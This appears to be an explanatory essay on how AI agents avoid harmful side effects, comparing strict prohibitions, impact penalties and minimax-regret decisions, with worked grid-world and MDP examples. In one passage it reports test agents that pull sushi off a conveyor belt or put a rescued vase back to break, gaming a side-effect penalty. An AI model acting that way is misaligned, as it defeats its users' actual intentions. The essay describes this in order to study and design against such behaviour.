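# Minimax Regret and the Avoidance of Side Effects When an Agent's Model Is Incomplete

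## What is a side effect, and what may the agent not know?

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change to the agent's surroundings that is not part of its task. A robot told to clean the kitchen floor also moves around, runs down its battery, opens doors and shifts furniture. Its owner expects most of this, but some of it may do harm. For example, an open door may let the cat out. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing when nobody knows how likely each possibility is. The regret of a choice is how much worse it is than the best choice in hindsight, and an agent that follows the rule makes the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

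An agent could use minimax regret to choose its actions, for example by weighing the time it would save by crossing a carpet against the worst harm the crossing might do. It could also use minimax regret to choose which permissions to ask its user for. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the central work on the subject, uses it only to choose questions. The agent in that paper changes nothing unless it knows that it is allowed to, however much time the change would save.

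### From penalties to questions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the problem its present form. It describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every such disruption in advance may not be feasible. The paper argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. It relates this problem to the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

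In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) described the same gap by splitting the reward into a task reward, which covers the job, and an environment reward, which covers how the agent should behave whatever its job is. Designers get the environment reward wrong more easily because it has to allow for everything that could happen outside the task.

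Much of the work after 2016 replaced the missing environment reward with a general penalty on change. At each step, the agent receives the task reward minus a weight times the distance between the present state of the world and some reference state. The weight lets a large gain justify a large change, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explained why this is useful in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent crossing a room should take a few extra seconds to walk around a vase rather than break it, but an agent making an omelette must break eggs. Both kinds of breakage are irreversible, so a strict rule against irreversible change would forbid the omelette at any reward, whereas a well-chosen penalty would prevent only the broken vase. In their view, strict rules work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid.

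Zhang and colleagues kept a strict rule and let the agent find out from the user what it must avoid. They contrasted this with the approach of Amodei and colleagues, which they described as penalising all side effects. That description is incomplete, because the 2016 paper also proposed an agent that is unsure of its own reward function and initially believes that a random change is more likely to be bad than good. Zhang and colleagues' 2018 formulation is closer to that proposal than to the penalties. It keeps the uncertainty about what the user minds, but its main method doesn't use probabilities, and it adds a user who can answer the agent's questions.

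### Markov decision processes

This research uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice that Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey first published in 1999, illustrates the MDP with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. The later work on side effects builds on this survey.

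An MDP has a set of states, each a description of the world at one moment, and a set of actions. The transition probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the world passes to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For instance, when the office robot tries to move to the next room, it might succeed 90% of the time and stay where it is the other 10%. Transition probabilities also cover events the agent does not cause, such as new mail arriving. The reward $r(s, a)$ is the immediate worth of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The model also has an initial state $s_0$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less.

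"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. Boutilier and colleagues pointed out that this is a property of the model and not of the world. If the past matters, the modeller can include the relevant part of it in the state, though this increases the number of states.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the total reward that it earns on average from the initial state, with discounting:

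$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Suppose the office robot earns 10 in every state where no mail is waiting and it carries none. Boutilier and colleagues followed it through six stages: the mailroom is empty, mail arrives, and the robot picks it up, moves twice and delivers it. The first and last stages earn 10 each, for a total of 20. Subtracting 1 for the pickup, each move and the delivery lowers the total to 16. A discount factor of 0.9 lowers it further to 12.2, mostly because the second reward comes late. When the reward covers only the assigned task, as in the work on side effects, the value of a policy is its task value, which does not include harm to anything else.

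In a factored MDP, a state is a list of values for separate features. The office robot's world has six features: its location (five possibilities), the tidiness of the laboratory (five degrees), and four yes-or-no features for mail and coffee. Together they make 400 states, and each additional yes-or-no feature doubles that number. This exponential growth is the main computational obstacle in the field. The factored form also lets the modeller describe most actions briefly, because they affect few features.

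The features are essential for defining side effects. Without them, "change" could only mean moving to a different state, which almost every useful action does. The features let us say that the robot's location changed while the vase stayed whole. Whether something counts as a change then depends on which features the modeller chose. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant part of the room under one description and constantly changing under another.

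### The robot and the switch

Zhang and colleagues explained their method with a small example. A robot stands in the bottom left corner of a grid floor plan that contains an open door (d1), two closed doors (d2 and d3), three boxes (b1, b2 and b3), a clean carpet and a switch that is on. The user tells the robot to turn the switch off as quickly as is safely possible. The quickest route crosses the carpet and dirties it. The alternatives lead through d1 and then d2, which the robot must open. On that side it can push b1 or b2 out of its way or walk around the boxes, which takes longer. The boxes may hold something fragile, but only the user knows what is in them.

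The original ranks these four routes from best to worst but gives no numbers. The task values below and the long route that changes nothing are invented for illustration. Only the differences between the values matter, so the scale starts at zero with the long route.

| Route | Features it changes, apart from the robot's location and the switch | Task value (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The long way round | none | 0 |
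| Through d2, walking around the boxes | d2 | 4 |
| Through d2, moving box b2 | d2, b2 | 5 |
| Through d2, moving box b1 | d2, b1 | 6 |
| Across the carpet | carpet | 10 |

A planner that knew only the task would send the robot across the carpet. To account for the user's wishes, Zhang and colleagues sorted the features into three sets. Free features are those the robot knows it may change, including its own location and the switch, because the task implies that it may change them. Locked features are those it knows it must not change, such as a priceless vase that the user has warned it about. All other features are unknown, which in the example means the doors, the boxes and the carpet. For the user, every feature is either free or locked. The robot's knowledge is incomplete, but Zhang and colleagues assume that it is correct, so any feature the robot takes to be free or locked is also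 free or locked for the user.

Under the prohibition, the robot treats unknown features as if they were locked. It therefore follows the safely-optimal policy, the one with the highest task value among those that change no locked or unknown feature. Here that policy takes the long way round and has a task value of 0. If the user would not have minded a dirty carpet, the robot has given up 10 in task value unnecessarily. The purpose of asking questions is to avoid this possible loss.

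In terms of Lindner and colleagues' split of the reward, the free and locked sets are an environment reward with only two penalty levels. Changing a free feature carries no penalty, and changing a locked one carries a penalty that no amount of task reward can outweigh. Real wishes are less clear-cut. The user might allow the robot to move a box a short distance, or to leave the inner doors open as long as the outer door d3 stays shut. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged such cases but set them aside in their main treatment.

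### What counts as a change

A side effect has occurred when a feature that the robot was not asked to change differs from its value in the initial state $s_0$. It is negative if the user minds. In their talk slides, Zhang and colleagues describe a negative side effect as a change to one of the human's locked features.

The comparison covers only the values of features, not what caused them to change. This causes no problem in the switch example, where nothing moves unless the robot moves it, but it does in a test built by Krakovna and colleagues. A dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the dish. Since nobody can restore an eaten dish, an agent penalized for departures from the initial state has a reason to take the food off the belt,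 and agents with such a penalty did so in the experiments. The 2018 prohibition also uses the initial state as its reference, so it would have the same problem. If a locked feature could change by itself, the robot would have to prevent the change for its policy to count as safe.

The natural fix is to count only the changes that the agent causes, but this leaves out harm that the agent merely fails to prevent. Under this definition, a robot that stands by while a vase reaches the end of a conveyor belt and breaks has caused no side effect. Neither version covers harm from things staying as they are. Door d1 is open at the start, so a robot that passes through it and leaves it open has changed nothing, even if the user would have preferred it shut.

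One can isolate the agent's own effects by comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also found a fault with this comparison. In another of their tests, the agent earns a reward by taking a vase off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the reference state, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Doing nothing can also be harmful, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent driving a car on a highway.

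Changes that the agent later undoes raise a separate difficulty. If the robot opens d2, walks through and shuts it again, the final state shows no trace, though the cat may have left in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues' prohibition covers every state along the way, so the robot may not open a locked door even for a moment. This is often stricter than the user would want. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that goes out shopping and leaves the front door open, letting the wind knock over a vase inside. Users would want that agent to go back and shut the door, but they would not want an agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues argue that undoing a change is welcome when the change was a means to the task, like opening the door, and unwelcome when it was the point of the task, like rescuing the vase.

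In the basic version, which the rest of the theory uses, a feature is either free or must never change. As an extension, the 2018 paper allows "revertible" features, which the robot may change as long as they are back at their initial values when the episode ends. The robot can then ask separately whether d2 may be open for a while and whether it may stay open.

### What the agent may not know

On the carpet route, which is worth 10, the robot may be certain that its wheels will dirty the carpet but not know whether the user minds. This is ignorance of the user's wishes, and in Zhang and colleagues' setting only the user can remove it.

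The robot may instead know that the user wants a clean carpet but not how likely its wheels are to dirty it. In that case, it doesn't know the transition probabilities. This differs from chance alone, because if the robot knew that the carpet gets dirty one time in ten, it could calculate an average, but it can't if it knows only that the probability is between one in a hundred and one in two. Asking the user may not help, since the user may not know either, but observation may.

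Alternatively, the robot may not know which features exist. If its model contains no carpet, the quickest route appears to cross bare floor and change only the robot's location. The robot takes that route without asking a question, and the prohibition does not stop it, because a feature missing from the model is neither locked nor unknown in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defined negative side effects broadly enough to cover all of these, as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when an agent operates in the open world. Its examples fit the division fairly well. A self-driving car that speeds through puddles and splashes pedestrians has a model that leaves out how much people dislike being splashed. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for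 seagulls that would not leave the road because the cars lacked knowledge of an action's effect, namely that edging forward would startle the birds away. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and carried on, smearing them around the house, presumably because its model did not include such things.

In the 2018 paper, the agent is ignorant only of the user's wishes. It "knows the complete MDP model", meaning that its list includes every feature and it knows how each action affects each feature, and with what probability. In the switch example, every action has a certain result. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, a three-page abstract of the work, stated the assumption about transitions separately. Saisubramanian and colleagues accordingly classed the method as one for deterministic side effects, with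 the uncertainty about the user's wishes already included in the agent's model. The guarantee that the robot will never change a locked feature therefore holds in an actual house only as far as the model is right.

Zhang and colleagues also assumed that users leave features unmentioned because they lack time, patience or foresight, and that users can say whether any feature is free or locked when the agent asks. *Beyond expert users* (2026), a study of agents that hold a conversation before proposing a solution, disputes this. Drawing on older psychological research, it argues that people form many of their preferences during the conversation, and it models a user who at any moment has preferences about only some of the features. The study concerns choosing between products, not household robots, but the objection still applies. Someone who has never thought about whether a robot may move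 box b1 may give permission on the spot and regret it later, and the 2018 agent would treat that permission as settled.

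## What does minimax regret recommend when the cost of a side effect is unknown?

Suppose the robot cannot reach its user and has to choose between the long way round and the carpet without knowing whether the user minds a dirty carpet, or how much. The robot that Zhang and colleagues describe would take the long way, because it treats the carpet as locked. A robot that chose its route by minimax regret would sometimes cross, depending on how bad a dirty carpet could be compared with the time saved.

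### Regret, maximin and expected value

A situation is one version of what the user might want. The agent has a set of situations it considers possible, but no probabilities for them. To weigh harm against the task, it needs a measure of value that includes both. Let $V(\pi; i)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in situation $i$, minus the cost of any side effects the user minds.

The regret of a policy in a situation is its shortfall from the best policy for that situation:

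$$R(\pi; i) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; i) - V(\pi; i)$$

Regret is zero if $\pi$ is the best policy for situation $i$, and otherwise positive. The maximum regret of $\pi$ is the largest regret it has in any possible situation:

$$MR(\pi) = \max_{i} R(\pi; i)$$

Minimax regret means choosing the policy with the smallest $MR(\pi)$. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, gave these definitions for MDPs with uncertain reward functions. They also stated the rule's guarantee. If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of 6, no other policy would have done better by more than 6 on average, whichever possible reward function is the true one.

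Two other rules use the same values. Maximin selects the policy whose worst value, $\min_i V(\pi; i)$, is highest. The expected-value rule requires a probability $p_i$ for each situation and selects the policy with the highest average, $\sum_i p_i V(\pi; i)$.

### Savage's reading of Wald

Maximin came before minimax regret. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who treated statistics as choosing actions under uncertainty. In 1939 Wald proposed that a statistician without prior probabilities should choose the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. After John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their book on game theory in 1944, Wald recast the problem as a game against Nature in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If "loss" means negative value, minimizing the largest loss is the same as maximizing the worst value,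 so Wald's rule is maximin.

In 1951 another statistician, Leonard Savage, gave "loss" a different meaning, the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) recalled that he had thought this was Wald's own idea until Wald disowned it. The mistake was easy to make because Wald regarded as typical those problems in which the best attainable value is zero in every situation, and in such problems the two meanings coincide. Savage avoided the word "regret" because he found it too emotional and likely to suggest that people always learn what they missed. The robot, for example, may never find out after taking the long way that it could have crossed.

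Savage thought Wald's version, maximin, untenable, and gave the example of a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. A new ladder would cost him 1. Using the old one gains him 1 if it is sound and loses him 10 through injury if it is not. Maximin recommends buying a new ladder, which is reasonable enough. But it recommends the same after a free inspection that points strongly to a sound ladder. If the inspection is wrong one time in a hundred, following its result gives him an average value of −1.09 when the ladder is defective, which is worse than the −1 he can be sure of by buying a new one.

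With minimax regret, the inspection matters. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, because he loses 1 instead of gaining 1. If he follows the inspection, his largest average regret is 0.09. This comes from the one in a hundred chance of using a defective ladder, which leaves him 9 worse off than he could have been.

### The long way or the carpet

The robot's problem has the same form. The long way round is worth 0 whether or not the user minds the robot crossing the carpet. The carpet route is worth $g$ if the user doesn't mind and $g - C$ if the user does, where $g$ is the task value gained over the long way and $C$ is the penalty for crossing. We assume that $C$ is larger than $g$, because otherwise the carpet route would be at least as good even if the user minds.

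| Route | Value if the user does not mind | Value if the user minds | Regret if the user does not mind | Regret if the user minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long way round | $0$ | $0$ | $g$ | $0$ |
| Across the carpet | $g$ | $g - C$ | $0$ | $C - g$ |

Taking the long way has a maximum regret of $g$, because the robot may give up the time saving without preventing any harm. Crossing the carpet has a maximum regret of $C - g$ rather than $C$, because the robot saves time even if it causes the harm. A robot that must choose one route therefore crosses the carpet exactly when $C - g < g$, that is, when $C < 2g$.

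Take $g = 10$, the figure used earlier for the carpet. If the penalty is 15, the maximum regret is 5 for crossing and 10 for the long way, so the robot crosses. If the penalty is 25, the maximum regret is 15 for crossing and still 10 for the long way, so the robot takes the long way.

Users may also mind a little, so the penalty could be anywhere between 0 and $C$. This does not change the answer, because each route's regret is largest at one of the two extremes, at 0 for the long way and at $C$ for the carpet.

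A maximin robot never crosses the carpet when $C$ is larger than $g$, because the worst value of that route is $g - C$, which is then below 0. It would give up a saving of 10 even if the penalty could be no more than 10.01, when the most it could lose overall by crossing is 0.01.

A robot that maximizes expected value decides whether to cross based on the probability $q$ that the user minds. Crossing is worth $g - qC$ on average, so the robot crosses when $q$ is below $g/C$. With $g = 10$, this threshold is 2/3 for a penalty $C$ of 15 and 0.4 for a penalty of 25.

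The minimax-regret robot crosses when $C$ is below $2g$, as does an expected-value robot that thinks the user is equally likely to mind or not. But the minimax-regret robot follows this rule whatever evidence it has about users, as long as both situations remain possible. Suppose it knows that nine users in ten mind about their carpets. With a penalty of 15, crossing is then worth 10 − 13.5 = −3.5 on average, but the robot still crosses.

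### A robot that may toss a coin

A policy may choose its actions at random, so the robot can also cross with some probability $p$. Its average regret is then $(1 - p)g$ if the user does not mind and $p(C - g)$ if the user does. Raising $p$ lowers the regret in one case and increases it in the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

$$(1 - p)\,g = p\,(C - g) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{g}{C}, \qquad MR = g\left(1 - \frac{g}{C}\right)$$

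This is a special case of Savage's solution to any problem with two actions and two situations. With $g = 10$ and $C = 15$, the robot crosses with probability 2/3 and has a maximum regret of 3.33. With $C = 25$, it crosses with probability 0.4 and has a maximum regret of 6. Both values are lower than the maximum regret of either route on its own.

| Rule, with $g = 10$ | Penalty $C = 15$ | Penalty $C = 25$ |
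|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, one route only | Cross (maximum regret 5) | Long way (maximum regret 10) |
| Minimax regret, random choice | Cross with probability 2/3 (maximum regret 3.33) | Cross with probability 0.4 (maximum regret 6) |
| Maximin | Long way | Long way |
| Expected value | Cross if the chance that the user minds is below 2/3 | Cross if that chance is below 0.4 |

The fraction $g/C$ appears in the table both as the robot's probability of crossing and as the expected-value threshold. To see why, suppose an adversary chooses the user's wishes to maximize the robot's regret. The adversary does best by making the user mind with probability $g/C$. The two routes are then worth the same on average, so every choice, random or not, has an average regret of $g(1 - g/C)$, and no policy can guarantee less. The adversary is only a device for finding the worst case, so the user need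 not wish the robot ill.

A robot that maximizes expected value gains nothing from the coin, because the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the two routes, which cannot exceed the larger of them. The coin helps under minimax regret because the robot averages its regret over the two outcomes before the coin lands. With a penalty of 25, this lowers the maximum regret from 10 to 6. But if the coin then sends the robot across the carpet, the robot faces a possible regret of 15, more than the 10 it would have risked by taking the long way. The average is a fair summary of what will happen if the robot makes many such choices with separate coin tosses, but it is harder to see why the user should care about the average when the robot makes a single journey across an irreplaceable carpet.

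Savage illustrated the random choice with an even-money bet, which is the two-route problem with $C = 2g$. Taking the bet gains or loses 1, and declining it is worth 0, so minimax regret recommends tossing a fair coin to decide whether to take it. He then imagined an offer of an even-money bet that car engines of the usual kind would be obsolete by 1970. Most people in 1954 would have thought it very sound to bet against this, yet the rule still recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on it. Savage concluded that nobody could defend the rule for every case.

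### Prohibition as the limiting case

For any finite penalty $C$, the robot that may toss a coin has some chance of crossing and causing the harm. This chance shrinks as the penalty grows, and is one in a hundred if the penalty could be as high as 1,000. But the average penalty for a user who minds stays at $(g/C) \times C = g$, which is 10 whether $C$ is 15, 25 or 1,000, because the chance of harm falls in proportion to the rise in the penalty.

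A robot that must choose one route stops crossing much sooner, as soon as $C$ exceeds $2g$. Above that threshold, it behaves in this example as it would under the prohibition, except that its restraint depends on $C$ and $g$. If the user needed the switch off urgently and $g$ rose from 10 to 13, a penalty of 25 would no longer keep the robot off the carpet.

As $C$ grows without limit, minimax regret approaches the strict prohibition of Zhang and colleagues. The probability of crossing, $g/C$, shrinks towards zero, and the maximum regret rises towards $g$. If the penalty has no upper bound, even a tiny chance of crossing has unlimited maximum regret. The long way has a maximum regret of $g$, so minimax regret also rules out crossing.

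Zhang and colleagues mention that a planner could enforce the prohibition with heavy penalties in the reward function instead of a constraint. How heavy depends on the planner's decision rule. If the planner treats the carpet as certainly locked and applies the full penalty for dirtying it, any penalty above $g$ keeps the robot off, because the planner is no longer uncertain about the user. Under minimax regret, a robot that may toss a coin to decide needs an infinite penalty to keep it off.

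The remaining regret, $g$, is the value lost because of the prohibition. If no route is safe, the robot cannot do the task at all, and $g$ equals the full value of the task.

The robot could recover this loss by asking the user. Savage thought minimax regret most acceptable when the maximum regret is small compared with what the alternatives could lose, and that it is usually small because information can be gathered at little loss. When the penalty is 25, tossing a coin reduces the robot's maximum regret from 10 to 6, which is still a large part of what is at stake. If the robot can instead ask the user, and the interruption counts as a loss of 1, it can take whichever route suits the answer, and its maximum regret is 1.

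One of Savage's examples has the same structure. Three coins are either one penny and two dimes or one dime and two pennies, and a player must guess which kind is the odd one out. A wrong guess costs 8. If he guesses by tossing a fair coin, his maximum regret is 4. For a fee of 1, he may inspect one of the three coins. If he picks it at random and guesses that the odd coin is of the other kind, he is wrong one time in three. His maximum regret is then 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, so the inspection is only just worth its fee.

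Savage also added a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. Neither affects the player's regret, because his choices can't change them. But a player who followed maximin would always guess "penny" and never pay for an inspection, because the tax makes the penny the worst case.

Likewise, the robot gains nothing under maximin by asking the user, because the worst case is a user who minds, and then the robot takes the long way and gets 0 whether or not it asks. If asking carries any penalty, a maximin robot will not ask. Under minimax regret, asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty is smaller than the regret that asking removes. This is a good reason to choose questions by regret even if one wants the robot to act as cautiously as it would under maximin. Zhang and colleagues combine the two in this way, although they limit the number of features the robot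 may ask about instead of penalizing each question.

### The bound on the penalty

Someone has to set an upper bound on the penalty before the maximum regret can be calculated. With $g = 10$, a robot that must choose one route crosses if the bound is 19 and takes the long way if it is 21, however likely a penalty near the bound is. If the designer raises the bound to 10,000 to allow for the remote possibility that the carpet is a museum piece, the robot takes the long way in every household.

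Savage saw the same difficulty for a manufacturer of paper napkins who must decide how much to spend on checking their quality without knowing how the public will react to a bad batch. He remarked that the minimax rule, rigorously applied to this ignorance, would put the manufacturer out of business unless he could find out more about the public. Savage advised using probabilities for the public's reaction and keeping the minimax rule for the state of the product, which a manufacturer can test cheaply. In the robot's case, the user's wishes correspond to the public's reaction, but the robot has no probabilities for them.

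Methods that plan for the worst case commonly depend on an assumed bound. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to decide who should receive job training, using records in which unrecorded traits such as motivation may have influenced who enrolled. Its method, which is closer to maximin than to minimax regret, requires the policymaker to set a numerical limit on how strong this hidden influence could be. In data from an American training programme, a method that assumes no hidden influence recommended training nearly everyone. As the limit rose, the paper's method narrowed its recommendation to people with more education and lower past earnings.

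Jin and colleagues also suggest choosing the limit by measuring how strongly the recorded traits influence enrolment and assuming that the hidden ones are about as strong. A robot's designer could similarly set the limit at the highest penalty that users have attached to household damage of the same general kind. This would be better than a guess, but it would not cover a user who cares about something in an unusual way, and such users are the reason for worrying about the worst case.

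Regan and Boutilier assume that the possible reward functions form a bounded set. The bounds may come from the user, an expert, earlier answers or watching what the user does. They then tighten these bounds by asking the user whether a particular reward is at least some number $b$. In the two-route case, where the penalty is anywhere between 0 and 25, the robot can choose a route without knowing the exact penalty. One question is enough if $b$ is 10, the value of the time saved by crossing. If the user says the penalty is at least 10, the long way has no regret, and if the user says it is less, crossing has none.

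### Harm and time on one scale

The subtraction $C - g$ makes sense only if harm and task value are in the same units. Doubling every number leaves $g/C$ unchanged, and so doesn't affect the choice of route. But the choice does depend on how much a quick job is worth relative to a clean carpet. If the designer decides that the user's time is worth twice as much as first assumed, so that $g$ is 20 while the penalty stays at 25, the robot that took the long way now crosses the carpet. To apply maximin to a choice between two definite routes, the designer only needs to know whether the user would rather have a slow job and a clean carpet or a quick job and a dirty one.

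Savage agreed that people can seldom write down such values accurately, but he knew of a few ways around the problem. Sometimes an ordinary quantity such as money, working hours or days in hospital is nearly proportional to what people care about and can stand in for it. When a problem has only two outcomes, success and failure, any two numbers in the right order will do. A cleaning bill and an hourly wage would put the damage to some carpets on the same scale as the robot's time, but would not do so for a broken heirloom or a cat that escapes through an open door.

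For such cases, Regan and Boutilier recommend the standard gamble, a method from decision analysis that turns a question about numbers into a choice between two options. In the carpet example, a user who minds a dirty carpet would choose between the long way for certain and the quick route with some chance of a dirty carpet. The user has no preference between them when that chance is $g/C$. If a user would accept a dirty carpet up to two times in five, then $g/C$ is 0.4, and a saving of 10 implies a penalty of 25. A designer could put this question to the most protective users before selling the robot and use the lowest answer to set the bound.

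Under the prohibition on actions, the robot never trades harm for time, so it does not need this exchange rate. The prohibition also simplifies the regret that Zhang and colleagues use to choose questions. The robot obeys the prohibition whatever the user answers, so two questions can differ only in the task value they make available, and the penalty $C$ does not appear in the calculation.

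## How is a minimax-regret policy computed in a factored MDP?

Finding the minimax-regret choice between two routes with one penalty takes a few lines of arithmetic. But a robot in a house with dozens of features has too many policies to compare one by one, and its user's wishes can vary in many ways at once. Regan and Boutilier's 2009 paper gave a method for such problems. Like Zhang and colleagues' setting, it assumes that the robot knows the transition probabilities and that only the reward is uncertain. A robot using this method weighs possible harm against task value when it acts, which Zhang and colleagues' robot never does.

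### Policies as visit counts

Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

$$f(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\right]$$

If the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot repeats one action in one state forever, the entry for that pair is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and every other entry is zero. The value of a policy is the reward for each state and action multiplied by the number of visits:

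$$V = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, f(s,a) = r \cdot f$$

Not every list of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The visits to each state $s'$ must equal the discounted arrivals from other states and from $s'$ itself, plus one if the robot starts there:

$$\sum_{a} f(s',a) = \mathbf{1}\{s' = s_0\} + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s,a), \qquad f \ge 0$$

These conditions are linear in $f$, so we can search over all policies with a linear program, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. To follow the resulting policy, the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $f(s,a)$ divided by the total visits to $s$. Randomized policies need no special treatment, because the average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure.

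The conditions depend on the transition probabilities $T$. If $T$ is uncertain too, as in the problems that Rigter (2022) considers in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the same policy has a different occupancy measure in each possible MDP.

### Side effects as unknown weights

The other ingredient is the feasible reward set $\mathcal{R}$, which contains every reward function the user might have. Besides being bounded, the set must have flat sides, so that a list of linear inequalities describes it. Regan and Boutilier weren't writing about side effects, but a reward with an unknown penalty for each changed feature fits their definition:

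$$r_w(s,a) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) - \sum_{k} w_k\, c_k(s,a), \qquad l_k \le w_k \le u_k$$

Here $c_k(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ changes feature $k$ from its initial value, and $w_k$ is the weight the user gives to that change. The robot knows only that $w_k$ lies between $l_k$ and $u_k$. A policy's value is its task value minus the sum, over all features, of $w_k$ times the expected discounted number of changes to feature $k$. This version applies a single penalty for opening a door, however long the door stays open. A designer who cares about the duration could instead penalize every step the door is open.

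Three routes in the switch example are the long way, the route through door d2 and around the boxes, and the route across the carpet. Their task values are 0, 4 and 10. Suppose the carpet's weight $w_c$ is anywhere between 0 and 12 and the door's weight $w_d$ is anywhere between 0 and 5. If we ignore the discount on the penalties, the routes are worth 0, $4 - w_d$ and $10 - w_c$.

To find the maximum regret of each route, it helps to compare two policies at a time. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, define the pairwise maximum regret of $f$ against an alternative $g$ as the most by which $g$ could turn out better:

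$$PMR(f, g) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \,(r \cdot g - r \cdot f), \qquad MR(f) = \max_{g} PMR(f,g)$$

When each weight has its own interval, the worst case for a given pair is easy to find. A feature that $f$ changes more often than $g$ gets its highest weight, and a feature that $f$ changes less often gets its lowest. If $f$ is the carpet route and $g$ is the door route, the carpet weight is 12 and the door weight is 0. The carpet route is then worth −2 and the door route 4, a difference of 6.

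| Route taken | Regret against the long way | Regret against the door route | Regret against the carpet | Maximum regret | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long way | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Through d2 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 11 | −1 |
| Across the carpet | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −2 |

Under minimax regret, a robot that must choose one route crosses the carpet, although that route has the lowest worst-case value of the three. Under maximin, it would take the long way. The door route has the highest maximum regret, even though it is at most 1 worse for the user than the long way, because the user may have wanted the door shut and not minded a dirty carpet. Under the prohibition, the robot would take the long way whatever the intervals were.

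### Constraint generation

The full problem is to find the policy $f$ that minimizes the largest value of $r \cdot g - r \cdot f$ over all feasible rewards $r$ and alternative policies $g$. Regan and Boutilier treat it as a game in which the robot chooses $f$ and an adversary replies with the $r$ and $g$ that maximize the robot's regret.

Writing down a constraint for every possible reply would take far too long, and most of the constraints would make no difference. Constraint generation adds them only as they prove necessary:

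1. Start with a short list of replies, or none, and any policy for the robot.
2. Find the adversary's best reply to that policy, which gives the policy's true maximum regret.
3. If this regret is no larger than the regret already allowed for, stop.
4. Otherwise add the reply to the list. Use a linear program to find the policy whose largest regret against the listed replies is smallest, and return to step 2.

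For the three routes, a robot that may choose at random needs four rounds. It starts with the long way.

| Round | Robot's policy | Largest regret against listed replies | Adversary's best reply | True maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The long way | none listed | Both weights 0, carpet route | 10 |
| 2 | The carpet | 0 | Carpet 12, door 0, door route | 6 |
| 3 | Carpet or door, half the time each | 3 | Carpet 0, door 5, carpet route | 5.5 |
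| 4 | Carpet with probability 11/17, otherwise the door | 3.88 | No worse reply exists | 3.88 |

From the second round on, the third column is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because the robot has so far faced only some of the possible replies. The last column is an upper bound, because it is the regret of a policy the robot could use. A designer short of time could stop after the third round, knowing that no policy has a maximum regret below 3.

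Randomizing reduces the maximum regret from 6 to 3.88, but the final policy never takes the long way. The robot always dirties the carpet or opens the door, and the user may mind either. Other researchers allow only deterministic policies, as in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026). Under that restriction, the robot in this example would cross the carpet every time.

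### Where the hard computation lies

The robot's side of each round is an ordinary linear program. Step 2 is harder because the adversary chooses a reward and a policy together, and the objective multiplies one by the other. Finding the best policy for a fixed reward means solving an ordinary MDP, and finding the worst reward for a fixed policy is a small linear program, but alternating between the two can stop short of the maximum regret. Suppose the robot takes the long way and the adversary begins with a carpet weight of 12 and a door weight of 0. The best policy for those weights is the door route, which gives a regret of 4. No other weights raise the regret of the long way against the door route, so the search ends there and misses the regret of 10 that a harmless carpet would give.

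In 2009 Regan and Boutilier avoided this problem with a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs can take very long to solve, and in 2010 Regan and Boutilier called this step the major computational bottleneck.

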